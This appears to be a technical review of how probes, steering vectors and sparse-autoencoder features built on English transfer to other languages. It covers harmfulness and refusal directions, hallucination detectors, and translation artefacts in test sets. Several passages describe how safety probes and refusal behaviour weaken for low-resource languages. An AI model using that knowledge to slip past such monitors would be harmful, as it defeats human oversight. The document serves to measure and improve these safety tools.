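# How well probes, steering vectors and dictionary features found on English work in other languages

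## What probes, steering vectors and dictionary features are, and what can go wrong in another language

Researchers use probes, steering vectors and dictionary features to read and adjust a language model's internal state as it processes text. A probe estimates whether the text has some property, such as harmfulness. A steering vector changes what the model does. Dictionary features break the internal state down into many small components, which researchers try to describe in words. All three rely on linear arithmetic (weighted sums and additions). Developers mostly build and check them on English text, then rely on them in models that people use in dozens of languages. Measured results outside English range from almost no loss in performance to near-chance performance.

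### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from them and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector that accumulates these changes at each token the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a score for every possible next token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) is of a common size, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

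The values of the residual stream at a chosen layer and token are its activations, written h below.

### The three tools

A linear probe turns h into a single score:

s = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and b is a constant. To make a harmfulness probe, a researcher runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model, records h, and fits w and b so that the harmful prompts score higher. Logistic regression, the usual method, also converts s to a probability, which doesn't change the order of the scores. The deployer then picks a threshold T and flags every text with s at or above T. The basic transfer test, as in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), is to fit w and b on English and apply them unchanged to prompts in another language.

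A steering vector usually starts from contrast pairs, texts that differ in one property and are otherwise alike. The researcher averages the activations on each side and subtracts:

v = (mean of h on harmful prompts) − (mean of h on harmless prompts)

While the model runs, the researcher adds this difference in means back in with a strength λ:

h ← h + λv

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) scaled v to length one and tried steering strengths from 0 to 3. They also used v as a probe, with v·h as the harmfulness score. The same vector can therefore serve as both a probe and a steering vector, and a fault in it can spoil both uses.

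Dictionary features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the standard form that Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, give, it has an encoding and a decoding step:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

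The vector f is much longer than h. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training pushes the network to keep ĥ close to h and most entries of f at zero. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary feature, and the matching entry of f is how strongly that feature fires. A language model then usually writes the feature's label from the texts that activate it most. Some features respond to the language of the text. Deng and colleagues found one at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B that fires strongly on Chinese and hardly at all on nine other languages.

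The bias towards English begins with the data. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English, so labelled harmful prompts are easiest to find in English. Interpretability research also favours English. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of work on syntax, describes an "overwhelming dominance of English" among the languages tested. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports that most SAEs are trained only on English. It argues that patterns frequent in English dominate the resulting dictionary, while features for rarer languages are weak or missing.

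### Ranking and flagging are different jobs

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, and *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) gives this definition as a formula.

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻)

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The score doesn't depend on the share of positives in the test set, which helps when comparing results across datasets where that share differs.

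This formula does not include the threshold T. If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC stays the same because no pair of texts changes order, but some harmless texts that were just below T are now above it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured how large this effect can be when a model update, rather than a change of language, moves the scores. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no AUROC in the main comparisons changed by more than 0.0058. An AUROC of 0.95 on Swahili prompts is good evidence that the probe ranks them well, but it doesn't show how many of them a threshold set on English will flag.

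### A simple picture of activations

Why would scores move when the language changes? A rough but useful model splits each activation into three parts:

h = μ_L + c + r

The first part, μ_L, is the language mean, which is the average activation at that layer over many texts in language L. The concept part, c, depends on whether the text has the property of interest. The remainder, r, is everything else, such as topic, length and wording.

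The idea goes back to early multilingual models. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, assumed that a sentence's representation is the sum of a language-specific part and a language-neutral part. They estimated the language-specific part as the mean representation of sentences in that language, and subtracted it. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, studied XLM-R, a model trained on 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they found the directions along which the model's activations vary most. After they subtracted each language's mean, these sets of directions were nearly the same across languages. In layers six to eleven of twelve, the average difference was no larger than a five-degree rotation would produce.

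*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) gives a more direct check in a translation model. After subtracting each language's own mean, a score for how tightly words cluster by concept rather than by language rose from 1.15 to 2.46. Subtracting one global mean raised it only to 1.76, so the offsets do belong to the individual languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) describes a similar sum for facts, with "Ottawa" plus "English" in one prompt and "Ottawa" plus "Dutch" in the other. Blending the two activations did not significantly change accuracy. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) describes the same arithmetic for current models. At each layer, it averages the activations in each language over parallel texts, then subtracts the average across languages, which leaves the part due to language.

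The picture is still an approximation. Libovický and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 73 languages a sentence was in from its multilingual BERT representation. Subtracting the means lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96% to 85%, which is still far above chance, so c and r also contain a good deal of language-specific information.

How much languages share also depends on the layer. Several teams have found that they share most in the middle of the network: *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports this for safety features, *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) for neurons tied to the same concept, and *LinguaMap* (2026) for the overall similarity of activations. The common explanation is that the first layers are still close to the input's words and the last layers are already producing the output's, so both depend on the language. There are exceptions: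 colour terms match best across languages in the early layers in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) places the most widely shared SAE features in early to middle layers. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) found that sharing rises and then falls across the layers in three model families, but they warn that measures of sharing disagree. In Qwen3-8B, two activations picked at random already have an average cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction), so a high similarity between languages may mean very little.

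### Three ways to fail

Putting the sum into the probe formula gives

s = w·μ_L + w·c + w·r + b

and each of the first three terms can cause its own kind of trouble.

**The scores shift.** The term w·μ_L is the same for every text in a language. Training on English absorbs the English value into b, so every Swahili score is shifted by w·(μ_Swahili − μ_English). Suppose harmless English texts score around 1 and harmful ones around 5, with the threshold at 3. If the shift is −4, harmless Swahili texts score around −3 and harmful ones around 1. The two groups are as far apart as before, but the probe flags almost nothing.

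Aziz and colleagues found something similar in three models and 23 languages. They took a harmfulness direction from ten languages with plenty of training text and applied it to the rest. The direction ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, even where the model often failed to refuse. But harmful prompts scored lower on average in languages with little training text, and thresholds from languages with plenty of it often fitted badly. These results don't match the sketch exactly, because the paper also describes the scores as smaller in magnitude, which suggests that they shrink somewhat as well as shift.

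**The concept direction turns.** Suppose harmfulness adds a step of length a along some direction d. If w has length one, that step changes the probe's score by only a·cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and d. As an analogy on a map, the harmful cloud of points might lie due east of the harmless one in English, but due north of it, at the same distance, in another language. A probe that measures only how far east a point lies cannot tell the two clouds apart in the second language.

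The measured angle between two languages' versions of a direction varies a lot. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in three tool-calling models, the cosine was 0.83 to 0.95 between Portuguese and Spanish, and 0.41 (an angle of about 66 degrees) to 0.82 between English and Hindi. Transfer was also weakest for English and Hindi. In the Llama model, directions from other languages lowered the target behaviour in Hindi by 5.4 percentage points, while Hindi's own direction lowered it by 39.6. This is what we would expect if the model represents the concept in Hindi, but along a different direction.

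**The signal is weak.** Here a is small compared with the scatter in w·r, so the two clouds almost coincide and no line separates them, wherever it is drawn. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) gives a clear example. Its probes were trained to tell correct from incorrect subject–verb agreement in XGLM-1.7B, a model that covers all seventeen languages in the study. In four of those languages, a probe trained and tested in the same language did no better than chance. If an English probe also fails in those four, that can't be counted as a failure to transfer, because there was no signal for it to find.

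A turned direction and a weak signal can produce identical test scores. If the remainders are roughly bell-shaped with the same spread σ in every direction, then

AUROC = Φ(a·cos θ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a = 2σ and no turn, AUROC is 0.92. Turn the direction by 60 degrees and it drops to 0.76. Halve the signal instead and it also drops to 0.76. What separates the two cases is the same-language baseline, the score of a probe trained and tested in the target language. It would be 0.92 after the turn and 0.76 with the halved signal. The baseline minus the English-trained probe's score is the transfer gap, here 0.16 in one case and zero in the other.

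In real data, a weak signal can also make a direction appear to have turned. When two clusters overlap, the difference between their means is mostly noise and can point in any direction. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-14B was nearly parallel to the English one for Belarusian but diverged for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba. In those three languages the harmful and harmless clusters were also poorly separated, with silhouette scores of 0.05 to 0.09, against 0.36 for English (1 is clean separation and 0 is overlap). The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not work reliably even in their own languages, and Ivanova concludes that they are too weak or noisy to be useful. The poor separation in Yoruba is hard to reconcile with the result from Aziz and colleagues, whose shared direction ranked Yoruba prompts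 well above chance. The two studies used different models and measures, though, and two groups can have a low silhouette score yet separate well along one direction, because the score reflects distances in all the dimensions it covers.

Dictionary features can fail in the same ways. Each row of W_enc, with its entry in b_enc and the ReLU, acts as a probe with a threshold of zero. A shift in the language mean can therefore turn a feature off, or keep it on, for every text in a language, whatever the text's label.

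### Resource level and typological distance

Studies usually try to explain such failures by how much text exists in the target language and how much its structure differs from that of English. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure either property.

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, but *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found limited consensus on what qualifies. Two papers that report results for "low-resource languages" may therefore have no languages in common. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) counted each language's Wikipedia pages and its labelled datasets in two large catalogues, then sorted languages into classes from 0 to 5. Class 5 has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese, and class 0 has 2,191. Aziz and colleagues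 classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, with above 1% as high, 0.1% to 1% as medium, and below 0.1% as low. The two scales often agree, but Dutch and Korean are both in class 4 while only Dutch is in the top Common Crawl tier. Schut and colleagues call Dutch and Chinese "lower-resource", although both are in that top tier.

Typological distance measures how much two languages differ in structure. Most studies take it from URIEL, a database of yes-or-no features of each language's syntax, sound system and inventory of sounds. Its distances run from 0 (identical) to 1 (as far apart as possible). According to *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (2024), URIEL's documentation gives conflicting formulas for the distance. Missing data is a bigger problem. *URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 31%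 of the languages with distances had no structural data, only default values. The revised database in that paper changes the distance between Croatian and Serbian, which are nearly identical, from 0.90 to 0.00.

Even a sound measure of the distance between languages does not show which kind of failure occurred. Across the 272 ordered language pairs in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, probe transfer fell as syntactic distance grew, with a correlation of −0.66. But the languages furthest from the others also tended to have the worst probes of their own (−0.74), so part of the apparent effect of distance may come from weak signal in those languages.

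## Preparing test data: machine translation, human translation and native text

Measuring the same-language baseline and the transfer gap requires labelled texts in the target language, which nobody has collected for most languages and most safety properties. Researchers therefore translate an English dataset and copy its labels across. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, did this with factual questions in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu because they knew of no comparable benchmark. Translation also makes results easier to compare across languages, because if the English and Swahili versions of a test mean the same thing, a difference in a probe's scores should come from the language rather than the content. Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, considered adapting their questions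 to the culture of each target language but decided against it because the versions would no longer have been parallel.

Translating a test set can make transfer look worse or better than it is. If a bad translation changes what a text means but the old label is kept, the probe's correct predictions are counted as errors. Even a good translation still has English topics and often English phrasing, which may suit an English-trained probe better than text originally written in the other language, and so may inflate its score.

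### When the label no longer fits the text

The best evidence on mistranslation comes from XNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Professional translators translated the English test into 14 languages, and the translated items kept their English labels. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, asked native speakers to label 200 items from scratch in each of English, Hindi and Urdu. The new labels matched the old ones 90.5% of the time in English, 66.5% in Hindi and 60% in Urdu. Labels differed on only 9.5% of the English items, which involved no translation, so most of the mismatch in Hindi and Urdu probably comes from the translations. In one Urdu item, a "pretty scary day" had become a beautiful day, so "It was a relaxing day" no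 longer contradicted it.

Machine translation did better here than professional translators. On new samples of 200 examples, speakers recovered the English label 80% of the time in Hindi and 71% in Urdu. XNLI had reported a similar check years earlier in French, where agreement was 83%, against 85% in English. It concluded that translation had lost nothing, which was reasonable given the French data, but the French result did not predict the lower agreement in Urdu.

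These errors also distort estimates of transfer. A version of XLM-R that Agrawal and colleagues trained on English paraphrases scored 14.5 points lower on the human-translated Swahili test than on the English one, and 13.6 points lower on the Urdu. On machine translations into the same two languages, the gaps were 10.3 and 6.3 points. The machine translations had fewer wrong labels, which could explain the smaller gaps, but they were probably also more literal, which may have made them easier for a model trained on English. Agrawal and colleagues emphasize a larger reduction, to 3.8 and 3.1 points, but those figures come from test sentences that had been translated into the target language and back into English, so the model was tested on English text.

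To estimate how much wrong labels would lower a probe's measured AUROC, suppose a test set has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and a share e of the labels in each class is wrong at random. AUROC compares one text labelled positive with one labelled negative, so there are three cases. Let A be the true AUROC.

- With probability (1 − e)², both labels are right, and the text labelled positive scores higher with probability A.
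- With probability e², both labels are wrong. The pair is upside down, and the probability is 1 − A.
- With probability 2e(1 − e), exactly one label is wrong. Both texts then belong to the same class, and the probability is one half.

Multiplying and adding gives

observed AUROC = (1 − 2e) × A + e

At e = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.95 becomes 0.86, and even a perfect probe can't score above 0.90.

The effect of translation errors on a probe's measured score depends on which labels they make wrong. Mistranslation can easily turn a dangerous request into nonsense, but it seldom turns a recipe into a dangerous request. If a tenth of the texts labelled harmful have become harmless and all other labels are correct, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 measures 0.905. When errors affect both labels, the score drops further if harmful texts are rare. For example, if 100 of 1,000 texts are harmful and 5%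 of the labels in each class are wrong, 45 harmless texts are labelled harmful. These make up nearly a third of all texts with that label, and the same probe's measured AUROC is 0.80.

The formula is linear in A, so two probes tested on the same set with wrong labels keep their order, but the gap between their scores is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.1, a true transfer gap of 0.10 is measured as 0.08. Wrong labels therefore exaggerate the drop from an English test to a translated one, but understate the gap between an English-trained probe and a same-language baseline on the same texts. Reporting only the drop attributes translation errors to the probe.

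Random errors in the training labels matter less than one might expect. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, with first showing that the classifier with the best AUROC on randomly mislabelled data also has the best AUROC on clean data. A baseline trained on a few hundred examples may still perform worse than that classifier. Translation errors also aren't random and probably cluster in idioms, names and long sentences, so the formula gives a rough estimate of the problem's size rather than an exact correction.

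### How good the translations are

Datta and colleagues published unusually detailed checks for their dataset, mTREx, which the next section uses for its detector results. Its questions are about the capital, country or official language of a place. They first tried several translation systems, some of which translated names by meaning. The company Future Shop became "shop of the future" in Hindi, and "Spectre" became "ghosts". GPT-4o-mini handled names best, so they used it for the whole set. They then checked 600 translations, 50 for each combination of question type and language, and judged about 90% correct. Accuracy was lowest for Hindi questions about official languages, at 80%, though with 50 items the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Most of the errors were variant spellings of names.

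Variant spellings matter more here than they sound. Datta and colleagues counted a model's answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, letter for letter, and the detector had to predict that verdict. When they checked the rule by hand, it was right in over 95% of English cases and over 88% of cases in the other languages. Take those figures at their lower limits and put them into the formula. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 everywhere would then score just over 0.90 in English and 0.84 elsewhere, before any translation error or real loss of signal. (The classes in mTREx are not balanced, so this only illustrates the size of the effect.)

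*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used reworded versions of 300 sentences to test feature labels in Serbian. A language model paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers judged whether each result kept the original meaning and read naturally. They accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases unchanged, 90.7% of the Russian and 70.7% of the Serbian. Every candidate had already passed an automatic check for similar meaning, so that check was not a substitute for human review. Most corrections were small, with a median of one to three words, and the Serbian validators agreed only moderately, so some of the rejected sentences were probably clumsy rather than wrong.

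Truthfulness tests give a more reassuring result. Calvo Figueras and colleagues produced a professional translation of TruthfulQA, 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions, in Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate the same questions, and they compared six instruction-tuned models on both versions, with another language model as judge. The average truthfulness scores were almost identical:

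| Language | Professional translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.2% | 71.3% |
| Catalan | 69.1% | 69.3% |
| Galician | 67.1% | 67.3% |
| Basque | 55.1% | 56.1% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But in an average comparison, about 100 answers received a different verdict in the two versions, often because of a single synonym, and these changes cancelled out. This matters little for a study that reports only averages, but one that compares individual prompts across languages, or builds contrast pairs from them, should expect considerable noise. The paper warns that a translator this good may not exist for every language, and that harder kinds of text may be translated less well. The experiment also scored models' answers rather than probes, and both versions were translations, so it doesn't show how either compares with original text by Basque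 speakers.

### Does translated text flatter a probe?

The second worry is that translated text differs from text originally written in the same language, in ways linguists call translationese. Zhang (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, found that human judges gave machine translation systems inflated scores when the test sets contained text that was itself a translation, and that in some cases the ranking of systems changed. If such text is easier for translation systems, it might also be easier for an English-trained probe.

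The most direct test is *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2020), which compared models trained for the XNLI task on original English text with models trained on machine-translated text. Training on translated text raised scores on every translated test set, but the advantage largely disappeared on 2,490 new test items that native Spanish speakers wrote for the study. This is good evidence that a translated test can show an improvement that doesn't exist on native text, although it comes from one well-resourced language and old models.

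That result is weaker evidence about English-trained probes, because the models that gained were the ones trained on translations. *XTREME* (2020) found a similar pattern when it compared a machine-translated question-answering test with the usual version, using two models. The machine-translated test underestimated the English-trained model's performance by 2.9 points and overestimated that of the model trained on translations by 4.0, with most of the difference coming from Thai. In a probing study, the model trained on translations corresponds to a same-language baseline trained on translated text. That baseline can learn patterns specific to the translations and score too high, which would exaggerate the transfer gap.

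A translated test keeps the topics of the original, however natural its phrasing. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on machine-translated versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general and professional knowledge, and on tests written in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian. The model rankings agreed closely where the native test covered similar school and professional subjects (a rank correlation of up to 0.89), and much less for facts about Sweden (0.51). After the team accounted for model size and general ability in the language, the translated score still clearly helped to predict the native one in four of the seven comparisons, but it added nothing significant for the Swedish facts. That test was also the only one without multiple-choice answers, so the format may explain part of the result. For a probe, results on translated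 prompts about American gun laws may be a poor guide to results on prompts about local politics or local slurs.

Native text also has features that translations rarely have, such as Hindi written in Latin letters. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested moderation models on hate-speech cases that native-speaking experts had written or validated. PolyGuard, the model with the best English result, ranked implicit hate above harmless lookalikes with an AUROC of 0.87 in English but 0.54 in romanised Hindi, although its training data included Hindi. Native annotators had little trouble with the Hindi cases. The researchers didn't test the same sentences in the usual Devanagari script, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the script and how much to the language.

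A decisive test for probes would run one English-trained probe on translated and native prompts that cover the same topics and are labelled in the same way. Some studies include both kinds of prompt. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses translated questions and questions written in authentic language for each target language. But the translated questions contain false premises and the others concern invented people and places, so scores on the two sets can't be compared directly.

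### Literal and localised prompts in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, which covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, comes closest to that test. It starts from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected Google Translate versions of these questions to make the literal prompts. The same speakers then made the localised prompts by rewriting each literal prompt the way people in their community would put it, keeping the harmful intent.

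The team ran both versions through Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. For English they took the difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts, r_en. For each target language they did the same twice, once with the literal and once with the localised prompts as the unsafe side. They then computed how much of the English direction each target direction r recovers:

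retained share = (r · r_en) / (r_en · r_en)

A value of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in another language move the activations as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. The layer 16 results are below, with the literal prompts first and the localised ones second.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
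| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

The literal prompts recover more of the English direction in ten of the twelve combinations, as one would expect if translated text makes an English-trained tool look more effective than it is. But the differences are tiny, at most 3.2 percentage points (for Hausa in Qwen2.5), and the paper gives no margin of error.

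The team also trained a logistic-regression probe on English activations, where it separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly. On the African languages, the average probability it assigned to harmful prompts being unsafe varied widely by layer. This average was often low for Hausa and Twi, sometimes higher for Amharic, and clearly higher for Swahili in Llama. In Mistral, it was fairly high for Swahili even though the Swahili direction pointed slightly away from the English one. The average can't show whether the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, because a shift in the language mean would also change it. The models' responses don't support the idea that localised prompts are harder to catch, since the average probability of a standard refusal was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones.

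There is a serious problem with the low percentages in the table. The unsafe prompts in each African language come from Do-Not-Answer, but the safe texts come from elsewhere: a Twi–English parallel corpus for Twi, and versions of Aya, a general instruction dataset, for the other three. Subtracting one from the other captures harmfulness together with every other difference between the sources, such as length, topic and whether the text is a question at all. A small retained share may therefore reflect mismatched data as well as failed transfer. The comparison between literal and localised prompts escapes this problem, because both directions subtract the same safe texts:

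r_literal − r_localised = (mean of h on literal prompts) − (mean of h on localised prompts)

The safe mean cancels out when the two versions are compared, which makes their near-equality the most solid result in the study. It's less surprising than it sounds, because some of the rewrites are very light. One Swahili rewrite only replaces one word for "fake" with another. Both versions also take their topics from an English dataset. The experiment shows that modest rewording by native speakers makes little difference to these measurements, but it doesn't test prompts that Hausa speakers thought up themselves. It also can't show much in languages that a model barely understands. For example, Qwen2.5 mistook one Twi prompt for Wolof and answered in French.

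### A procedure

There is strong evidence that translation makes some labels wrong, but only limited evidence that it inflates the scores of English-trained probes. The two errors can cancel out, so it makes sense to test for both.

1. **Build a parallel set.** Translate the English test set with the best system available for that language and have a speaker correct it. Translate the two sides of a contrast pair together. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) recounts how separate translation of paired sentences in XNLI reduced the number of words they shared, which gave models a false cue. Harmful and harmless texts must also come by the same route, or a probe can score well by telling translations from originals.

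2. **Have speakers check the labels.** Give them the target-language text without the English original or its label, and ask them to label it from scratch. Include some English items with English speakers as a control. With 200 items, the margin of error is about 4 points at 90% agreement and 7 points at 65%. Score the probe again on the items where the speakers confirmed the label.

3. **Collect a native set.** Ask speakers to write harmful texts and harmless lookalikes on topics that matter locally, in the scripts they really use, and have several other speakers label them. Native text isn't automatically clean: in the French cases that Sabadin and colleagues used, annotators called 55% of the supposedly harmless lookalikes hateful. Their simulations suggest about 200 cases per language to detect one language with an error rate 10 points above a norm of 10%, and about 800 to detect a difference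 of 5 points. Those numbers apply separately to harmful and harmless texts.

4. **Run the same probe on both sets.** Leave its weights and threshold alone. Train a same-language baseline for each set as well, since one set may simply be harder than the other.

If the probe does worse on the parallel set than on the native one, its score on the items that speakers confirmed can help explain why. If the score recovers on those items, that suggests translation damaged some of the others. If it stays low, the two sets probably differ in topic or difficulty, and the baselines should show the difference.

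If the probe does worse on the native set than on the translations, the local topics may be the cause, or the translations may have inflated its score. Translating the native set into English helps to separate the two. If the probe also does badly on the English version, the problem is the topics, and more English training data about them might fix it. If it does well there, the problem is the language or the phrasing, and speakers can narrow it down by rewriting some of the parallel prompts in their own words, more freely than in the Swahili example. A lower score on those rewrites would be direct evidence that phrasing carried over from English had been helping the probe.

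## Measuring how much an English-trained probe loses

In the standard experiment, researchers train one probe per language on the same labelled questions and test each probe on every language. The scores go in a table called a transfer matrix, with one row per training language and one column per test language. The diagonal holds the same-language baselines. Below, A(en→ur) means the AUROC of an English-trained probe on Urdu texts.

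Papers often report one number from this matrix: how far the English-trained probe falls when it moves from English texts to Urdu ones. That number is the sum of two others:

A(en→en) − A(en→ur) = [A(en→en) − A(ur→ur)] + [A(ur→ur) − A(en→ur)]

The first bracket is how much harder the property is to read in Urdu, even for a probe trained on Urdu. The second is the transfer gap, the only part of the loss that comes from having trained on English. A developer can hope to recover roughly that much by training an Urdu probe or correcting the English one. The useful comparison is therefore between two probes scored on the same texts, in one column of the matrix, rather than between the English probe's scores across its row.

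A fair matrix also needs the same amount of training data and the same rule for choosing the layer in each language. With parallel data, the researcher should hold out the same questions in every language, because otherwise a probe may have trained on a translation of a test question. Small gaps need a margin of error, which the researcher can estimate by redrawing the test texts at random many times, scoring both probes on each draw and measuring the spread of the difference.

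### Hallucination detectors in five languages

The two brackets can differ greatly in size, as Datta and colleagues found. They asked two Mistral models (7 and 24 billion parameters) and two Llama models (8 and 70 billion) the factual questions in mTREx and multiple-choice exam questions in science and the humanities. They then used a small neural network with 256 hidden units, rather than a linear probe, to predict whether each answer was wrong. This detector read the last layer at the first token of the answer. They filled in the diagonal and the English row of the matrix, then added a detector trained on all the languages pooled.

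These are some of the results for the version that reads the output of the attention module, averaged over the four models:

| Questions | Test language | English detector on English | Own-language detector | English detector | Pooled detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | German | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Capitals | Hindi | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Capitals | Bengali | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
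| Capitals | Urdu | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Countries | German | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Official languages | Urdu | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Science exam | Bengali | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

On capitals in Urdu, the English detector scores 0.52, which is barely better than guessing and 0.28 below its English result. The weaker signal in Urdu accounts for 0.10 of that drop, and the transfer gap accounts for the other 0.18. The Urdu-trained detector's higher score shows that the signal is present in Urdu.

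The drop from the English score overstates the transfer loss on the Bengali science questions. The English-trained detector scores 0.15 lower on them than it does in English, but a detector trained on Bengali does only 0.02 better, so retraining would recover almost nothing. On the German questions about countries, the drop of 0.21 understates the transfer gap of 0.26, because the German-trained detector does better in German than the English-trained one does in English.

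A percentage loss also depends on which score the drop is divided by. The paper's main text gives the Urdu loss on capitals as more than 34%, which is the 18-point drop divided by the lower score, 52. Dividing by the baseline of 70 gives 26%. Differences in AUROC avoid this problem.

Datta and colleagues' main finding is that when a detector is trained and tested in the same language, its score falls less from English to Urdu than the models' accuracy does. On capitals, the models' accuracy fell from 77% in English to 26% in Urdu, while the detector's AUROC fell only from 0.80 to 0.70. So the models' internal states still carry information about which Urdu answers are wrong, even when most of them are. The contrast is a little smaller than it looks, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the detector lost a third of its lead over guessing.

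Pooling the training data brings the Urdu score back to 0.67, close to the baseline. This helps a developer who has some labelled Urdu data, but it isn't evidence that one direction works for all five languages, because a network with a hidden layer can learn a separate rule for each language.

For the same reason, these results can't show whether the concept direction has rotated. A shift in the language mean doesn't change a linear probe's AUROC, but it can scramble a network's ranking by pushing the activations into a region where the hidden units respond differently. Datta and colleagues illustrate the failure with an invented case where wrong answers sit on the left in English and on the right in Urdu. Such a reversal would give a detector an AUROC near 0, whereas the average of 0.52 looks more like no relation between the detector's scores and whether the answers are wrong.

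In one model, Mistral 7B, the English detector that reads attention scored below chance on Urdu capitals, at 0.41. This is weak evidence of a partial reversal, because the version that reads the fully connected part of the layer scored 0.53, and averaging over the first ten answer tokens raised the attention version's score to 0.61. The test set also contained few correct answers. Mistral 7B answered 14% of the 500 Urdu questions about capitals correctly, or about 70, and 5% of those about countries, or about 25.

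The difference between the two types of question is more stable. Across all the languages tested, the transfer gap was 0.12 to 0.34 on the factual questions and only 0.02 to 0.07 on the exam questions. Exam baselines were often lower, which left less to lose, but this can't fully explain the difference. In German, the baselines for capitals and science are nearly equal (0.74 and 0.73), while the gaps are 0.12 and 0.03. The first answer token may be part of the reason. It is an option letter in the exam questions, but begins a word in the target language in the factual ones. The model uses the last layer's activations to predict that token, so they may be more alike across languages when the token is a letter. This is conjecture, and asking the factual questions in multiple-choice form would test it.

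### Is transfer the same in both directions?

Xiao and colleagues tested probes on every pairing of training and test language among English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao. The probes had to distinguish questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", from questions without one, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" Annotators wrote the opposite version of each English question, GPT-4o translated the set and linguists checked the results. For each language and layer, the team trained a linear classifier on the activations at the question's last token and tested it on all eight languages, which gives 64 scores per layer.

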